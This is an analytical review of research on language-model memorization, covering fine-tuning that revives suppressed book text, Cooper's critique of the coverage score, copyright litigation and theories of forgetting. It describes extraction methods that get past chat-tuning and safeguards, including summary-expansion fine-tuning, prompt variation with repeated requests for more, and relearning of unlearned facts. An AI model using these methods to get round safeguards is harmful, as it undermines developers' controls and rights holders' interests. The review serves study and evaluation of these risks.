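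Llama's developers release both base and chat versions, so researchers can compare them. *Memorization: A Close Look at Books* (Ma, Domingo and colleagues, 2025) does this for Llama 3.1 70B, using nine books from Project Gutenberg, a free library of mostly old texts. The researchers gave the model 500 tokens of a book, let it write the next 30 by greedy decoding, and moved along the book in steps of 30. They scored each continuation against the book's actual text by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct tokens the two texts share divided by the number of distinct tokens in the two combined. A score of 1 means that both contain the same set of tokens, though not necessarily in the same order.

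The base model's median score was above 0.4 for five of the nine books, including a perfect 1 for *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, and below 0.2 for the other four. Two of those four were obscure, and the other two were controls that Project Gutenberg added after the model's training cutoff. The chat version scored close to zero on all nine.

Ma and colleagues then fine-tuned both versions to continue passages from 43 other Gutenberg books. With 500 or 1,000 passages, the chat model's scores rose for the five books the base model knew, and *Alice* reached about 0.9. The two obscure books did not improve, and neither did the two controls, which suggests that the gains did not come merely from better imitation of old prose. Across a larger set of 32 books, scores after fine-tuning correlated with the number of Goodreads ratings (a coefficient of 0.5), probably because popular books have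 more copies online.

The measure is looser than the 50-token standard, and low scores on it mean little. When the models were asked to generate whole books from only the opening, the chat version scored highest on the two control books. The researchers suggest that instruction tuning may have surfaced newer material, but shared common words are a simpler explanation.

#### Where the weights changed

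The fine-tuning method, LoRA, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of extra numbers that adjust them. Ma and colleagues divided each adjustment by the weight it applied to. Only about 14 percent of the weights changed by more than 1 percent, and about 0.15 percent changed by more than their original size. The large relative changes were concentrated in the earliest layers, where the share of affected weights was about seven times higher in the attention parts than in the others.

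They conclude that sparse, localized changes are enough to undo the suppression. But in a model of this size, 0.15 percent is still about 100 million weights, and a relative measure heavily emphasizes tiny weights that barely move in absolute terms. The comparison is also between the chat model before and after the extra fine-tuning, so it does not show where chat training had altered the base model. They could have tested the claim by applying only the early-layer changes and checking whether the books came back, or by fine-tuning the chat model on an unrelated task to see whether the changes fell in the same places.

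### Text that the base model had not lost

Whenever these researchers could test a related model without conversational training, it could still recite much of the text. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct completed most of the strings that ChatGPT had emitted, and the Llama 3.1 base model had memorized the five books that fine-tuning restored to its chat version. Nasr and colleagues plausibly suggest that this happens because pretraining lasts far longer than fine-tuning, so the later stages have little opportunity to overwrite what pretraining stored.

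The experiments therefore show that suppression is reversible, but they do not test whether the same methods recover passages lost through interference. Testing this would require a passage that an early checkpoint reproduced and the finished base model did not, and neither OpenAI nor Meta has published the intermediate checkpoints of these models.

Ma and colleagues found that fine-tuning the Llama base model to continue books did not raise its scores, and with 500 passages it slightly lowered them. This hints that the base model did not hold much latent text from the books it was tested on, since practice at reciting similar books might have brought some of it out. But nine books are too few to be sure.

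Newer chat models are harder to attack, but they can still reproduce pretraining text. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tested commercial models in August and September 2025 and extracted some book text despite safeguards in the models and the systems around them, though GPT-4.1 produced only about 4 percent of one book before refusing to continue. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Expand on Summaries Unearths Pretraining Texts* describes extracting much more text from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 after fine-tuning them on a writing task. There appears to be no published test of this kind on a model released in 2026.

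## Fine-tuning on one author's novels and recalling other authors' books

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on novels by Haruki Murakami to expand plot summaries into prose. They then gave the models summaries of passages from books by 32 other authors. For some of these books, the models produced hundreds of consecutive words of the original, although the fine-tuning data contained no text from those books.

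The researchers, who include the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg, also report that the models reproduced up to 85 to 90 percent of a book. In September 2026 Cooper published a critique that rejects this figure but accepts that the models reproduced long passages. The two results come from different measurements, and the long passages are much better evidence that pretraining text has resurfaced.

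### The summary task

Liu and colleagues chose 81 copyrighted books by 47 contemporary authors and split each one into excerpts of 300 to 500 words. They had GPT-4o write a detailed summary of each excerpt, about half as long as the original, and told it to mention the characters and keep the order of the sentences. Each fine-tuning example consisted of a summary, an instruction to write a text of a given length in the author's style, and the original excerpt as the answer. A company building a tool for fiction writers might fine-tune a model in a similar way.

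The researchers tested each model only on books outside its fine-tuning data. For 30 of the books, they fine-tuned the models on other books by the same author, using between 329 and 5,736 examples. For the remaining 51, they fine-tuned only on Murakami's novels. They then gave each model summaries of the held-out book's excerpts and collected 100 outputs per summary. An average book had about 300 excerpts, so each model wrote roughly 30,000 texts per book, about 100 times the book's length.

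The prefix test gives the model the opening of a passage, while this method gives it a summary. But the summaries are so detailed that nobody could write them without the book, so neither test shows what someone without it could extract.

### The coverage score

The headline figure is a score called book memorization coverage, or bmc@5, where 5 is the minimum length of a match in words. Liu and colleagues compute it for one book and one model as follows:

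1. They remove the punctuation from the book and mark every word as uncovered.
2. They compare each output with the whole book, not just with the excerpt that the summary describes, and find every run of at least five consecutive words that occurs in both.
3. They delete from each run any stretch of five or more words that also occurs in the prompt, because a summary can contain exact phrases from the book. They keep the remainder only if it still has at least five words.
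4. They mark the words in the surviving runs as covered.
5. After going through all the outputs, they divide the number of covered words by the length of the book:

bmc@5 = covered words / all words in the book

One match in any output is enough to cover a phrase, and Cooper points out that it also covers every other place the phrase occurs in the book. A score of 50 percent therefore means that half of the book's words appeared somewhere in 30,000 outputs, in any order and in pieces that may be as short as five words.

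The researchers also report the longest run of words that a single output shares with the original text, and the number of distinct shared runs longer than 20 words. These figures are easier to interpret. The longest covered block reaches 3,761 words for *The Hunger Games*, but it combines matches from different outputs and can consist of many short ones.

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o averaged 7.36 percent coverage across the 81 books, and its longest run was 26 words. It followed the plot but wrote its own prose. To save money, the researchers measured this baseline only for GPT-4o, but they say the other two models behaved the same way in a preliminary experiment.

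### High coverage with and without long passages

Fine-tuning raised average coverage to 35 percent for models trained on other books by the same author, and to 49 percent for models trained on Murakami's novels. The 51 books in the Murakami tests include many bestsellers, and coverage was higher for books with more Goodreads ratings (rank correlation 0.70), so the difference does not mean that training on Murakami's novels works better than training on an author's own.

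In the table, coverage is only loosely related to long passages. The model in the last row was fine-tuned on other books by Joan Didion, who wrote the essays. The models in the other rows were fine-tuned only on Murakami's novels.

| Book | Model | Coverage | Longest run in one output | Distinct runs over 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Coraline* | GPT-4o | 91.9% | 394 words | 249 |
| *Sapiens* | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.1% | 445 words | 1,379 |
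| *The Hunger Games* | GPT-4o | 79.2% | 467 words | 485 |
| *Verity* | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 51.4% | 20 words | 0 |
| *The Love Hypothesis* | GPT-4o | 43.0% | 17 words | 0 |
| *Slouching Towards Bethlehem* | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 32.8% | 406 words | 49 |

The 467-word run is the longest in the study and close to the longest the test could have found. For this measure, the researchers compared each output only with its own excerpt, and the excerpts are at most about 500 words long. The test therefore can't distinguish a model that can recite a page and a half from one that can recite a whole chapter.

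DeepSeek-V3.1 has much higher coverage for the thriller *Verity* than for Didion's essays, but it reproduced 406 consecutive words of the essays and never more than 20 of the thriller. Cooper counted 24 such cases among the 243 combinations of book and model, with coverage between 20 and 51 percent but no run longer than 20 words. The models may have memorized these books in small fragments, or coverage may be high even for books they have not memorized at all.

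### How a match can arise without memorization

Suppose a model has never seen the ferry passage, which is 65 words long. It receives this summary (invented, like the passage itself):

> The harbor master on Marrow Island signals the ferry with a brass bell, twice as a rule and three times in winter. His late wife often ran along the quay in smart shoes.

The model expands the summary 100 times. Most of its sentences share nothing with the original, but three of them do:

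| Sentence in an output | Run shared with the passage | Words |
|---|---|---|
| At dusk the harbor master rings a brass bell and coils the ropes. | the harbor master rings a brass bell | 7 |
| In winter he rings it three times, so that the crew can hear it over the wind. | In winter he rings it three times | 7 |
| His wife always had to run the length of the quay to catch the boat. | had to run the length of the quay | 8 |

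None of these runs shares five consecutive words with the summary, so the trimming step removes nothing. They cover 22 of the 65 words, for a score of 34 percent. That is about the average for the same-author tests, yet the model has memorized nothing. It took the bell, the winter and the wife from the summary and used ordinary English for the rest.

This example illustrates two of Cooper's objections. The first is that five words are too few to rule out coincidence; the usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. The second is that the summaries supply names, events and distinctive words in the right order, and a capable model can rearrange these into short runs that match the book. The released code encourages this for GPT-4o by instructing the model to use every sentence of the summary in order and leave out no detail. Cooper says the code for the other two models does not appear to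 contain this instruction.

According to Cooper, researchers could add up short matches, but they would first have to use a negative control to measure how many occur by chance. For this study, that would mean running the whole procedure on books published after the models' training data ended, which Liu and colleagues did not do.

### New measurements in the revised paper

Liu and colleagues released a revised version in November 2026 with new measurements relevant to both objections. It doesn't mention the critique, and there appears to be no separate reply or independent replication.

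The most useful analysis breaks coverage down by match length. The researchers assigned each covered word to the longest matching run that contained it.

| Fine-tuning data | Average coverage | From runs of 5–9 words | 10–19 words | 20–49 words | 50 words or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murakami, tested on other authors | 48.5% | 76.6% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 5.6% |
| Other books by the same author | 35.2% | 89.8% | 6.7% | 1.8% | 1.7% |

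The usual minimum of about 37 words falls within the 20–49 column. Multiplying these shares by the average coverage gives a rough estimate of how much of an average book would count under that minimum, which is 2.7 to 5.7 percent in the Murakami tests and 0.6 to 1.2 percent in the same-author tests. By the field's standard, about nine-tenths or more of the reported coverage does not count as evidence of memorization.

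These low estimates probably understate what the models remember. A run ends at the first wrong word, so a nearly perfect recitation with an error every 15 words would appear in the table as a series of short matches. The models also reproduced a few books at length, which the averages don't show. In runs of 50 words or more, GPT-4o reproduced 69 percent of *Coraline* and 44 percent each of *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*, and Gemini reproduced 42 percent of *Sapiens*.

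#### The chance level

The revision also estimates how much coverage arises by chance. In pairs of unrelated books, runs from one book covered an average of 0.9 percent of the other. When the researchers compared a book with the fine-tuned models' outputs for an unrelated book, the average was 11.1 percent. Both figures are far below 35 and 49 percent, so the researchers conclude that their main results reflect memorization.

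The 11.1 percent is higher than the 7.4 percent that GPT-4o scored before fine-tuning, even though the untuned model was writing about the right book. Fine-tuning on novels evidently makes a model use more of the short phrases that novels share. Some of the increase in coverage after fine-tuning therefore does not come from memory, and comparing against the untuned model overstates recall.

The true chance level is probably higher than 11.1 percent, because this control uses summaries of unrelated books. Those summaries do not contain the names and events of the book under test, so the control removes the leakage that Cooper was worried about. In the ferry example, a summary of another story would be unlikely to produce a harbor master, a brass bell or a run along the quay.

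#### Overlap between summary and book

In a separate test for leakage, Liu and colleagues measured how much of each excerpt's wording, names and meaning its summary preserved, and compared this with the longest match the models produced for that excerpt. Across 73,170 combinations of excerpt and model, all the correlations were between −0.09 and 0.09, so more revealing summaries did not lead to noticeably longer matches.

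This supports the view that the long passages do not come from the summaries. It provides little evidence about the short matches, because the researchers correlated overlap with the longest match instead of with coverage. A revealing summary could add dozens of five-word matches to an excerpt without lengthening its longest match. The summaries also all came from the same instructions, and on average they contained 57 percent of the names in the original. A more direct test would compare these summaries with much vaguer ones.

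Measuring how much of the coverage comes from recall requires testing the fine-tuned models on novels written after their training data ended. If the models covered 30 percent of such a novel, an average of 35 percent for older novels would be very weak evidence of recall.

### What the long passages show

A model that matches 400 consecutive words of a book has memorized them. Cooper agrees that the longest matching runs are reproduced from the book, and considers it effectively impossible to produce even a 200-word run from a summary.

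When Liu and colleagues gave a model the summary of one excerpt, it sometimes reproduced a different excerpt from the same book. Among reproduced runs longer than 20 words, 39.9 percent of GPT-4o's, 21.1 percent of Gemini's and 14.3 percent of DeepSeek's came from a different excerpt. For *Midnight's Children*, 23 different summaries led models to reproduce the same excerpt. Leakage from the summaries is a poor explanation for these runs, because a summary of one scene can't supply the exact wording of another.

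The recited excerpts tended to resemble the ones the researchers had asked for. They were 4.4 times as likely as randomly chosen excerpts to fall in the tenth of the book most similar to the summary. The researchers infer that models store memorized text as a network of related meanings, and that fine-tuning makes the whole network easier to activate. The measurements show that a related description can make a model recite a passage, but not how the weights store it.

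These results support a narrower conclusion than the headline. Fine-tuning on a summary task can make commercial models recite long passages of books that are not in the fine-tuning data. The models recite a large part of a few very popular books, but only a small part of most.

### How the choice of fine-tuning data matters

Liu and colleagues found closely matching results with authors other than Murakami. They repeated the experiment with five randomly chosen pairs of authors, fine-tuning on one author in each pair and testing on the other. The results correlated with those of the models trained on Murakami at 0.92 or higher on each of the four measures.

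To find out whether any fine-tuning data would do, they tried two other sources and tested the models on Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. One source was the novels of Virginia Woolf, which are in the public domain and almost certainly in the models' pretraining data. The other was SimpleStories, a collection of machine-written stories that the models had probably never seen. Fine-tuning on Woolf worked about as well as fine-tuning on Murakami. The synthetic stories worked much less well:

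| Model | Coverage after Murakami | Longest run | Runs over 20 words | Coverage after synthetic stories | Longest run | Runs over 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.3% | 425 words | 551 | 19.4% | 18 words | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.8% | 326 words | 589 | 28.2% | 64 words | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 50.6% | 244 words | 142 | 20.3% | 90 words | 11 |

In the conference version of the paper, Liu and colleagues called the result for synthetic stories "near-zero extraction". Cooper objects that the same coverage, 19.4 percent, can't count as near zero in a control and as evidence in the main experiment that a model has memorized a fifth of a book. The GPT-4o result is a particular problem for the coverage score. Fine-tuning on synthetic stories tripled the model's coverage from 6.3 percent, but its longest run stayed at 18 words, so there was no sign that it could recite more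 of the book.

The difference is much clearer in the long runs. GPT-4o produced 551 distinct runs longer than 20 words after training on Murakami and none after training on synthetic stories. The summaries of the Atwood novel were the same both times, so some property of the fine-tuning data must have contributed to the contrast.

Liu and colleagues think that this property is overlap with pretraining, and that fine-tuning on text the model already knows reconnects it to other text it has stored. But Murakami's and Woolf's writing, unlike the synthetic stories, is also literary prose by humans, and Cooper suggests that fine-tuning on such prose may make a model better at writing like a real book. That could lead to more short matches. It can't by itself produce a 425-word match, but it may make the model more likely to continue in the words of a book it has memorized.

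Gemini and DeepSeek also produced long passages after fine-tuning on synthetic stories, which suggests that the fine-tuning data doesn't strictly need to overlap with the pretraining data. But there is no full baseline for these two models, so it is unclear whether the fine-tuning was responsible. Fine-tuning the models on human-written novels published after their training data ended would be a good test. If they again produced long passages, the style of the data would be enough to explain the effect without overlap. All of the evidence about Woolf and the synthetic stories also comes from a single, very well-known book.

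### Suppressed or latent

The researchers describe the recovered text as latent memorization, but chat training may only have suppressed it. Outsiders can't tell which is true of GPT-4o or Gemini because they can't access versions from before chat training.

For the revision, Liu and colleagues ran the experiment on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta also released without chat training. The version without chat training reached coverage of up to 92.0 percent, with a longest stretch of 2,680 words (probably joined from several outputs, since one excerpt has at most about 500). The chat version's coverage was between 10.5 and 24.5 percent, close to the level the researchers attribute to chance, and rose to between 49.7 and 80.3 percent after fine-tuning on Murakami's novels. The pattern was the same for two French novels, although the fine-tuning data was entirely in English.

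So this model had mostly suppressed the books. It still had them when chat training began, and a modest amount of fine-tuning on other books brought much of the text back. Ma and colleagues found the same in the smaller Llama 3.1 70B. Liu and colleagues' results on the commercial models probably have the same explanation, but the researchers cannot confirm it.

Google's filter kept blocking text from Gemini after the fine-tuning. Gemini often returned an empty reply with the book's title and a notice that it had stopped because of recitation. Some of its scores are therefore too low.

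Some models recite books without any such fine-tuning. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper and other researchers tested 17 models with downloadable weights on 50 books. Memorization varied widely, but in the most extreme case Llama 3.1 70B reproduced all 300-plus pages of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* nearly word for word. The model needed only one short prompt to begin, so Cooper contrasts this result with the scattered fragments that make up most of the coverage score.

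Those models had not been trained as chatbots, so there was less to suppress the text. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) adds that Llama 3.1 70B is not strictly a base model, because Meta gave it some further training after pretraining. Its memory of the book survived that training. *Extracting books from production language models* describes how researchers also extracted books from commercial chatbots without fine-tuning, by trying many variations of a prompt and then repeatedly asking for more.

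### Where the models learned the books

The three fine-tuned models tended to cover the same books and the same words. Their scores for individual books correlated at 0.90 or above. The words covered by each pair of models overlapped 90 to 97 percent as much as one model would be expected to overlap with itself. Liu and colleagues conclude that the companies trained on much the same text.

That is plausible, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. All three models received the same summaries, so a summary that makes a phrase easy to guess does so for every model, and coverage consists mostly of runs under ten words. Cooper also notes that the extra instruction to GPT-4o makes the models' scores hard to compare. Agreement among runs of 50 words or more would be much stronger evidence. The published figures include some suggestive examples, such as Gemini and DeepSeek each reproducing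 runs of 400 words or more from *Slouching Towards Bethlehem*.

To test whether the models could have learned the books from ordinary web pages, the researchers searched for the 50 longest passages from each book in two public collections of web text, which together contain more than 8 trillion tokens. About 61 percent of the passages, and about 90 percent of those longer than 150 words, had no exact match in either collection. Since 80 of the 81 books are in Books3 or Library Genesis, two collections of pirated books, the researchers think the companies probably trained on complete copies.

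Most of this gap disappeared when they ignored differences in capitalization and punctuation. Only about 13 percent of the passages longer than 150 words were then missing from both collections, so most of the longest passages were available on the open web in a slightly different form. The other 13 percent are harder to explain this way, but the two collections cover only part of the web. Finding the books in the pirated collections adds little evidence, because those collections are so large that they would include almost any popular title.

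The authors care whether a model saw a complete book or many scattered quotations, but both involve repeated exposure. Well-known passages appear on many websites and in many reviews, which would explain why the most popular books were recalled most fully. These results offer little reason to expect the same for an obscure text that appeared once in pretraining.

### Cost and copyright

Cooper also criticizes the researchers for not saying what the experiments cost. Producing 100 outputs for every excerpt of 81 books takes about 810 million tokens per model, even if each book is short. Cooper estimates that this would cost between $11,500 and $14,400 at OpenAI's prices for GPT-4o alone, or roughly $140 to $180 per book. Fine-tuning adds only about $300. A user who wants one famous passage might need far fewer attempts, but rebuilding a book from the fragments the outputs cover would require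 a copy of the book to put them in order.

These details matter because lawyers have started to use the research. Cooper made the criticism public because prospective plaintiffs had asked Cooper about citing it. One legal question is whether a model's weights contain copies of the works it has memorized. If they do, distributing the model could infringe copyright in countries that would not have permitted any of the training. In November 2025 the High Court in London ruled against Getty Images on this point in its case against Stability AI, finding that the company's image generator does not store its training data. A week later, a Munich court reached the opposite conclusion about song lyrics in OpenAI's models. In the United States, the dispute is mostly about fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. Judges in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta* accepted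 that defense for training in 2025, but Liu and colleagues stress that neither case included evidence of outputs that reproduced the plaintiffs' books. They argue that if users can easily extract books, the outputs could replace sales and weaken the defense. Authors Alliance's *On Memorization* (2026) quotes this passage at length. Cooper accepts that models can be copies of what they have memorized, but denies that these experiments show a substitute for buying the book.

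## Why a trace can survive when recall fails

Cooper considers it well established that fine-tuning can surface text a model memorized in earlier training. Researchers have offered several explanations. One is that forgetting is a failure of retrieval, in which fine-tuning changes how the model responds to a prompt but leaves what it learned earlier in place. Another is that some fine-tuning returns the model to the conditions of pretraining, when its only task was to continue documents. A third is that the weights behind a memorized passage also support general language ability, so later training cannot easily erase the passage without harming that ability. More than one of these can be true, but they lead to different predictions about which fine-tuning data should revive a passage.

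### Failed retrieval

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan proposed a version of this explanation in 2023, which they called implicit inference. They argued that a model's output depends partly on which task it infers from the prompt, and that fine-tuning biases this inference toward the tasks in the new data. That would explain why a chat model answers the opening of the ferry passage with a remark about ferries. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) cites this work for the finding that a different prompt can restore a lost capability.

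Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, tested the idea by training a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthday and an employer. They taught the model to answer questions about these people, then fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 people it had never encountered. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100 percent to about 10 percent.

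At each checkpoint they also retrained a copy of the model on half of the original questions and tested it on the other half. The copies scored nearly 100 percent throughout those 150 steps, and 96 percent at the end of the fine-tuning. They could not have guessed the answers, because an invented name gives no clue to a birthday. The model still stored the facts but had stopped using them to answer that kind of question.

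#### Facts that return without any old data

That recovery required some of the old questions, but Palit and colleagues found that some forgotten facts returned while the model trained only on new ones. They pretrained a transformer, the type of network that language models use, on two groups of invented people whose details, such as hometowns, came from separate lists of possible answers. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers all came from the second group's list. Recall of the first group's facts collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then slowly declined.

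Palit and colleagues explain the collapse by a shift that affects all the old facts at once. Every question about a hometown has much the same form, so learning new hometowns moves the network's internal representation of all such questions in the same direction. In their simplified model,

rate of change of an old fact's representation ≈ −α × δ

where α, between 0 and 1, measures how much the questions have in common, and δ is the average error signal from the new facts. When all the new answers come from one list, the error signals agree and δ is large. When the answers come from both lists, the signals mostly cancel, and the model forgets only gradually.

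The shared shift makes the new towns outrank the old ones but barely changes how the old facts differ from one another. Because the network rescales its signals to a fixed size just before the output, growth in the shared component shrinks the component that distinguishes one person from another. The model needs that second component to learn the new facts individually, so further training reduces the shift and the old facts reappear. Smaller changes specific to each fact keep accumulating and cause the slow decline. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shared shift from the model's output scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

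Palit and colleagues then fine-tuned the 1-billion-weight OLMo 2 on new facts and tracked real facts it had previously answered correctly. Recall of the old facts collapsed both when the new facts were about invented people with randomly assigned attributes and when they were about real products whose manufacturers the model did not know. It recovered only with the invented people. Palit and colleagues think this is because a type of product hints at a type of manufacturer, so the shift continues to help the model and training never reverses it. Removing the largest direction from each weight update restored most of the old facts in both cases, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. They studied only one pretrained model, and the two kinds of new facts also differ in other ways.

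These experiments concern facts, which require only one short correct answer, whereas a single wrong token can make a recitation fail. A shared shift could hide a whole passage, and reversing that shift could bring it all back, but the slower changes should make passages recover less reliably than facts.

#### How long the trace lasts

If fine-tuning first hides old material and only later destroys it, revival should depend on how long the fine-tuning ran. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured both stages in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*. They pretrained models on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped using the omitted rules in their output, but lost the ability to interpret those rules in a prompt only after orders of magnitude more training.

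Cutting the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, to a third also slowed the two stages by different amounts. The models took about three times as long to stop using the deleted rules and about nine times as long to lose their internal representations of them. Steps in the same direction add up in proportion to their number, while random steps partly cancel and add up only in proportion to the square root of their number. The researchers infer that consistent updates from the new data stop the old output, while accumulated noise slowly erases the internal representations.

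They found the same order of events in a small model pretrained on English and French. After fine-tuning on English alone, it stopped generating French well before step 100. When the researchers reintroduced French before the model's internal representations began to degrade, it recovered the language immediately. When they reintroduced French later, the model relearned it much less readily. Millions of sentences had reinforced the model's French, so a single memorized passage may remain easy to recover for a much shorter time.

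### The key-value account

Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, describe failed retrieval in terms of how a memory is addressed. In a key-value memory, a key works like an entry in a book's index and the value is the text on the page. Forgetting can mean that a lookup no longer reaches the right page. They use a mathematical result that any linear layer trained by gradient descent can be written in this form:

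final weights = starting weights + Σ (input at step n × error signal at step n)

The output of a linear layer trained by gradient descent includes a sum over all training steps, in which past inputs are the keys and error signals are the values. A new input that resembles an old one retrieves the correction the network received at that step. Because no term leaves the sum, Gershman and colleagues say that linear layers never forget, although they can lose access to what they stored.

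They illustrated this with a small image classifier that learned to tell handwritten zeros from ones, then T-shirts from trousers. Accuracy on the digits fell from about 99 percent after the first task to about 9 percent after the second. They then multiplied the keys from the first task by a factor β. As β increased, the network could classify the digits again without any retraining. They show the recovery in a graph but state no final accuracy.

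The 9 percent score suggests misdirected output. The network had four possible answers, so random guessing would score about 25 percent, and a much lower score probably means it was sorting digits into clothing categories. But the recovery is much weaker evidence that the weights still held the first task. A trained network contains only the total of the sum, not the separate terms. If one step adds 3 and a later one subtracts 3, both terms appear in the formula, but nobody can recover them from a total of 0.

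Strengthening the keys therefore requires a separate record of the training, and it has the same effect as this change to each layer:

new weights = final weights + (β − 1) × total change made by the first task

The procedure adds first-task information back from outside the network. It shows what reactivating a memory could look like, but ordinary fine-tuning has no outside record of earlier training to draw on. There is also evidence that models lose material permanently. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's limited capacity causes a minimum amount of forgetting, even when developers replay old data.

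### A return to pretraining conditions

Nasr and colleagues explained divergence as a return to predicting ordinary text. If the conditions of pretraining are what matter in other cases too, mixing pretraining data into any fine-tuning should help the model keep or recover old text.

Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, ran the most detailed experiments on such mixing, but for a different purpose. They trained models with 150 million weights on 4 billion tokens, mostly general web text, with 4 million tokens from a target subject (mathematics, computer code or instruction following). In the standard schedule, the model trained on all the web text first and the target data last. In the replay schedule, some web text moved into the final stage, with total training held constant. The replayed web text was new to the model.

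Data efficiency was calculated from loss on unseen text from the target subject. A value of 1.5 means the standard schedule would need 1.5 times as much target data to reach the same loss. With the best share of replay, efficiency was 1.09 for code and up to 1.87 in the other subjects. The benefit was largest when pretraining had included little target data.

Replay also helped Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion weights. Meta has not released the models' training data, so Kotha and Liang replayed text from similar public collections. Accuracy rose by up to 4.5 percent on a web-navigation task and by up to 2 percent on questions in Basque.

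These results concern how well a model learns something new. Kotha and Liang did not measure recall of old text, and the replayed text was fresh, so no particular passage got a second exposure. They suggest that replay helps by slightly reducing a spike in loss at the start of fine-tuning and by keeping the model from overfitting a small dataset. Neither effect involves a hidden memory becoming accessible, so the study does not directly support the idea that pretraining conditions revive verbatim text.

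*Forgetting in Language Models* is closer to the question because it studies the loss of old capabilities. It reports that replaying text the model generates itself works as well as replaying real pretraining data to prevent this loss. A model can therefore maintain its old abilities using only what its weights still contain, much as Li and colleagues revived some email addresses using pairs the model had generated. But a model can retain its abilities without being able to recite a given page.

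### Storage shared with general language ability

The ferry passage contains both ordinary English and details peculiar to it. To recite it, a model may need to store little about the passage itself beyond the points where a competent writer would have chosen other words. Huang and colleagues' comparison of twin models also suggested this. If so, later training on ordinary English would maintain much of what the model uses to recite the passage.

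Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, tested how separable the two are. They trained small models on 20,000 children's stories, plus 100 items repeated 128 times. The repeated items were ordinary stories in one version and included strings of random tokens in the other. The researchers then used two methods to find the neurons most responsible for the repeated text and switched them off.

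Removing the ordinary stories damaged the model's general predictions more than removing the random strings did. One method removed the random strings almost cleanly but worked poorly on the stories. The researchers also proved, for a simplified network, that gradient descent does not reach a solution that keeps memorized text separate from general features.

Ghosal and colleagues' remedy is to reserve some neurons for memorization during training. Each document activates its own subset, and developers delete all the reserved neurons afterward. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, this closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated and unseen stories, without harming predictions on new stories. This partial success shows that the entanglement depends on how developers train a model. They leave robustness to deliberate extraction for future work.

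#### Curvature of the loss

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, reached a more optimistic result with a different method. Curvature measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. Curvature is high for a single memorized passage because a small change to the weights can stop the model from reciting it. But each passage is sensitive to different directions, so the directions that serve individual passages look flat when curvature is averaged over many texts. The directions that serve language in general remain curved because nearly every text uses them.

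The researchers used about 20 million tokens to estimate the average curvature of the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 model, then split its weight matrices into components by curvature. In one layer, the flattest half of the components responded 23 percent more strongly to memorized passages than to other text, while the most curved tenth responded 26 percent more strongly to the other text.

The researchers then deleted the flattest components. Their company, Goodfire, reports in its summary, *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, that recitation accuracy fell to between 3 and 16 percent of its original level. Logical reasoning held up or improved slightly, but arithmetic and recall of facts got worse. Goodfire cautions that the method may miss some memorized text.

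The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Merullo and colleagues removed memorized text in bulk and accepted the loss of some facts and arithmetic, which apparently use the same rarely active components as the memorized text. Ghosal and colleagues tried to remove particular stories from a model that had learned to write by reading similar ones. A model's memory of verbatim text can be separable from its reasoning and still overlap with its knowledge of facts or of a genre.

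Flat directions may also explain why a passage could outlast a great deal of later training. Training on ordinary text changes the weights little along these directions, so it rarely disturbs what is stored there. This is consistent with the near-zero cosine that Eichin and colleagues measured for rare passages, but it is an inference from the geometry. Neither study establishes how well such passages survive ordinary fine-tuning, and a memory that is hard to remove deliberately could still fade gradually.

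### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Data that should revive text | What should return | Unrelated or synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed retrieval | Data in the same form as the lost material, or data that undoes the shift hiding it | Everything hidden by the same change, whatever its subject | Should work if the form is right |
| Return to pretraining conditions | Ordinary documents to continue | Whatever the model memorized best | Unrelated documents should work, and synthetic text should work less well the less it resembles pretraining text |
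| Shared storage | Text with similar language and structure | Natural prose and regular patterns, but few random strings | Should work only as far as it shares that structure |

Experiments on deliberate unlearning provide the clearest comparison of the effects of form and subject. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, started from a Llama 2 chat model that had learned facts about 200 fictitious authors and trained it to stop answering questions about ten of them. They then tried to revive the ten authors' full names using two sets of fine-tuning data, one with other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born, and one with questions about the full names of different authors.

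Training on questions of the same form revived the names far better than training on questions about the same authors. Under one unlearning method, a few steps on same-form questions brought the names back, while many steps on same-author questions recovered nothing, even though those questions could include the authors' names. Yoon and colleagues also repeated an earlier benchmark that had found related subjects most effective. Most of that advantage disappeared once they gave each dataset the same number of training steps. In one of the three tests, even meaningless "Lorem ipsum" filler worked about as well as text on the right subject.

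This fits failed retrieval well. But unlearning trains a model to stop giving a particular kind of answer, and practice at giving that kind of answer may simply reverse the training. Passages lost to interference never went through such training, so the kind of answer practiced may matter less for them.

In experiments by Liu and colleagues, synthetic stories revived much less text than Woolf's novels did with the same summary-expansion task, which suggests that form alone is not enough. The difference could come from the novels' overlap with the pretraining data, which would fit a return to pretraining conditions, or from their literary style, which would fit shared storage. The experiments cannot distinguish these explanations.

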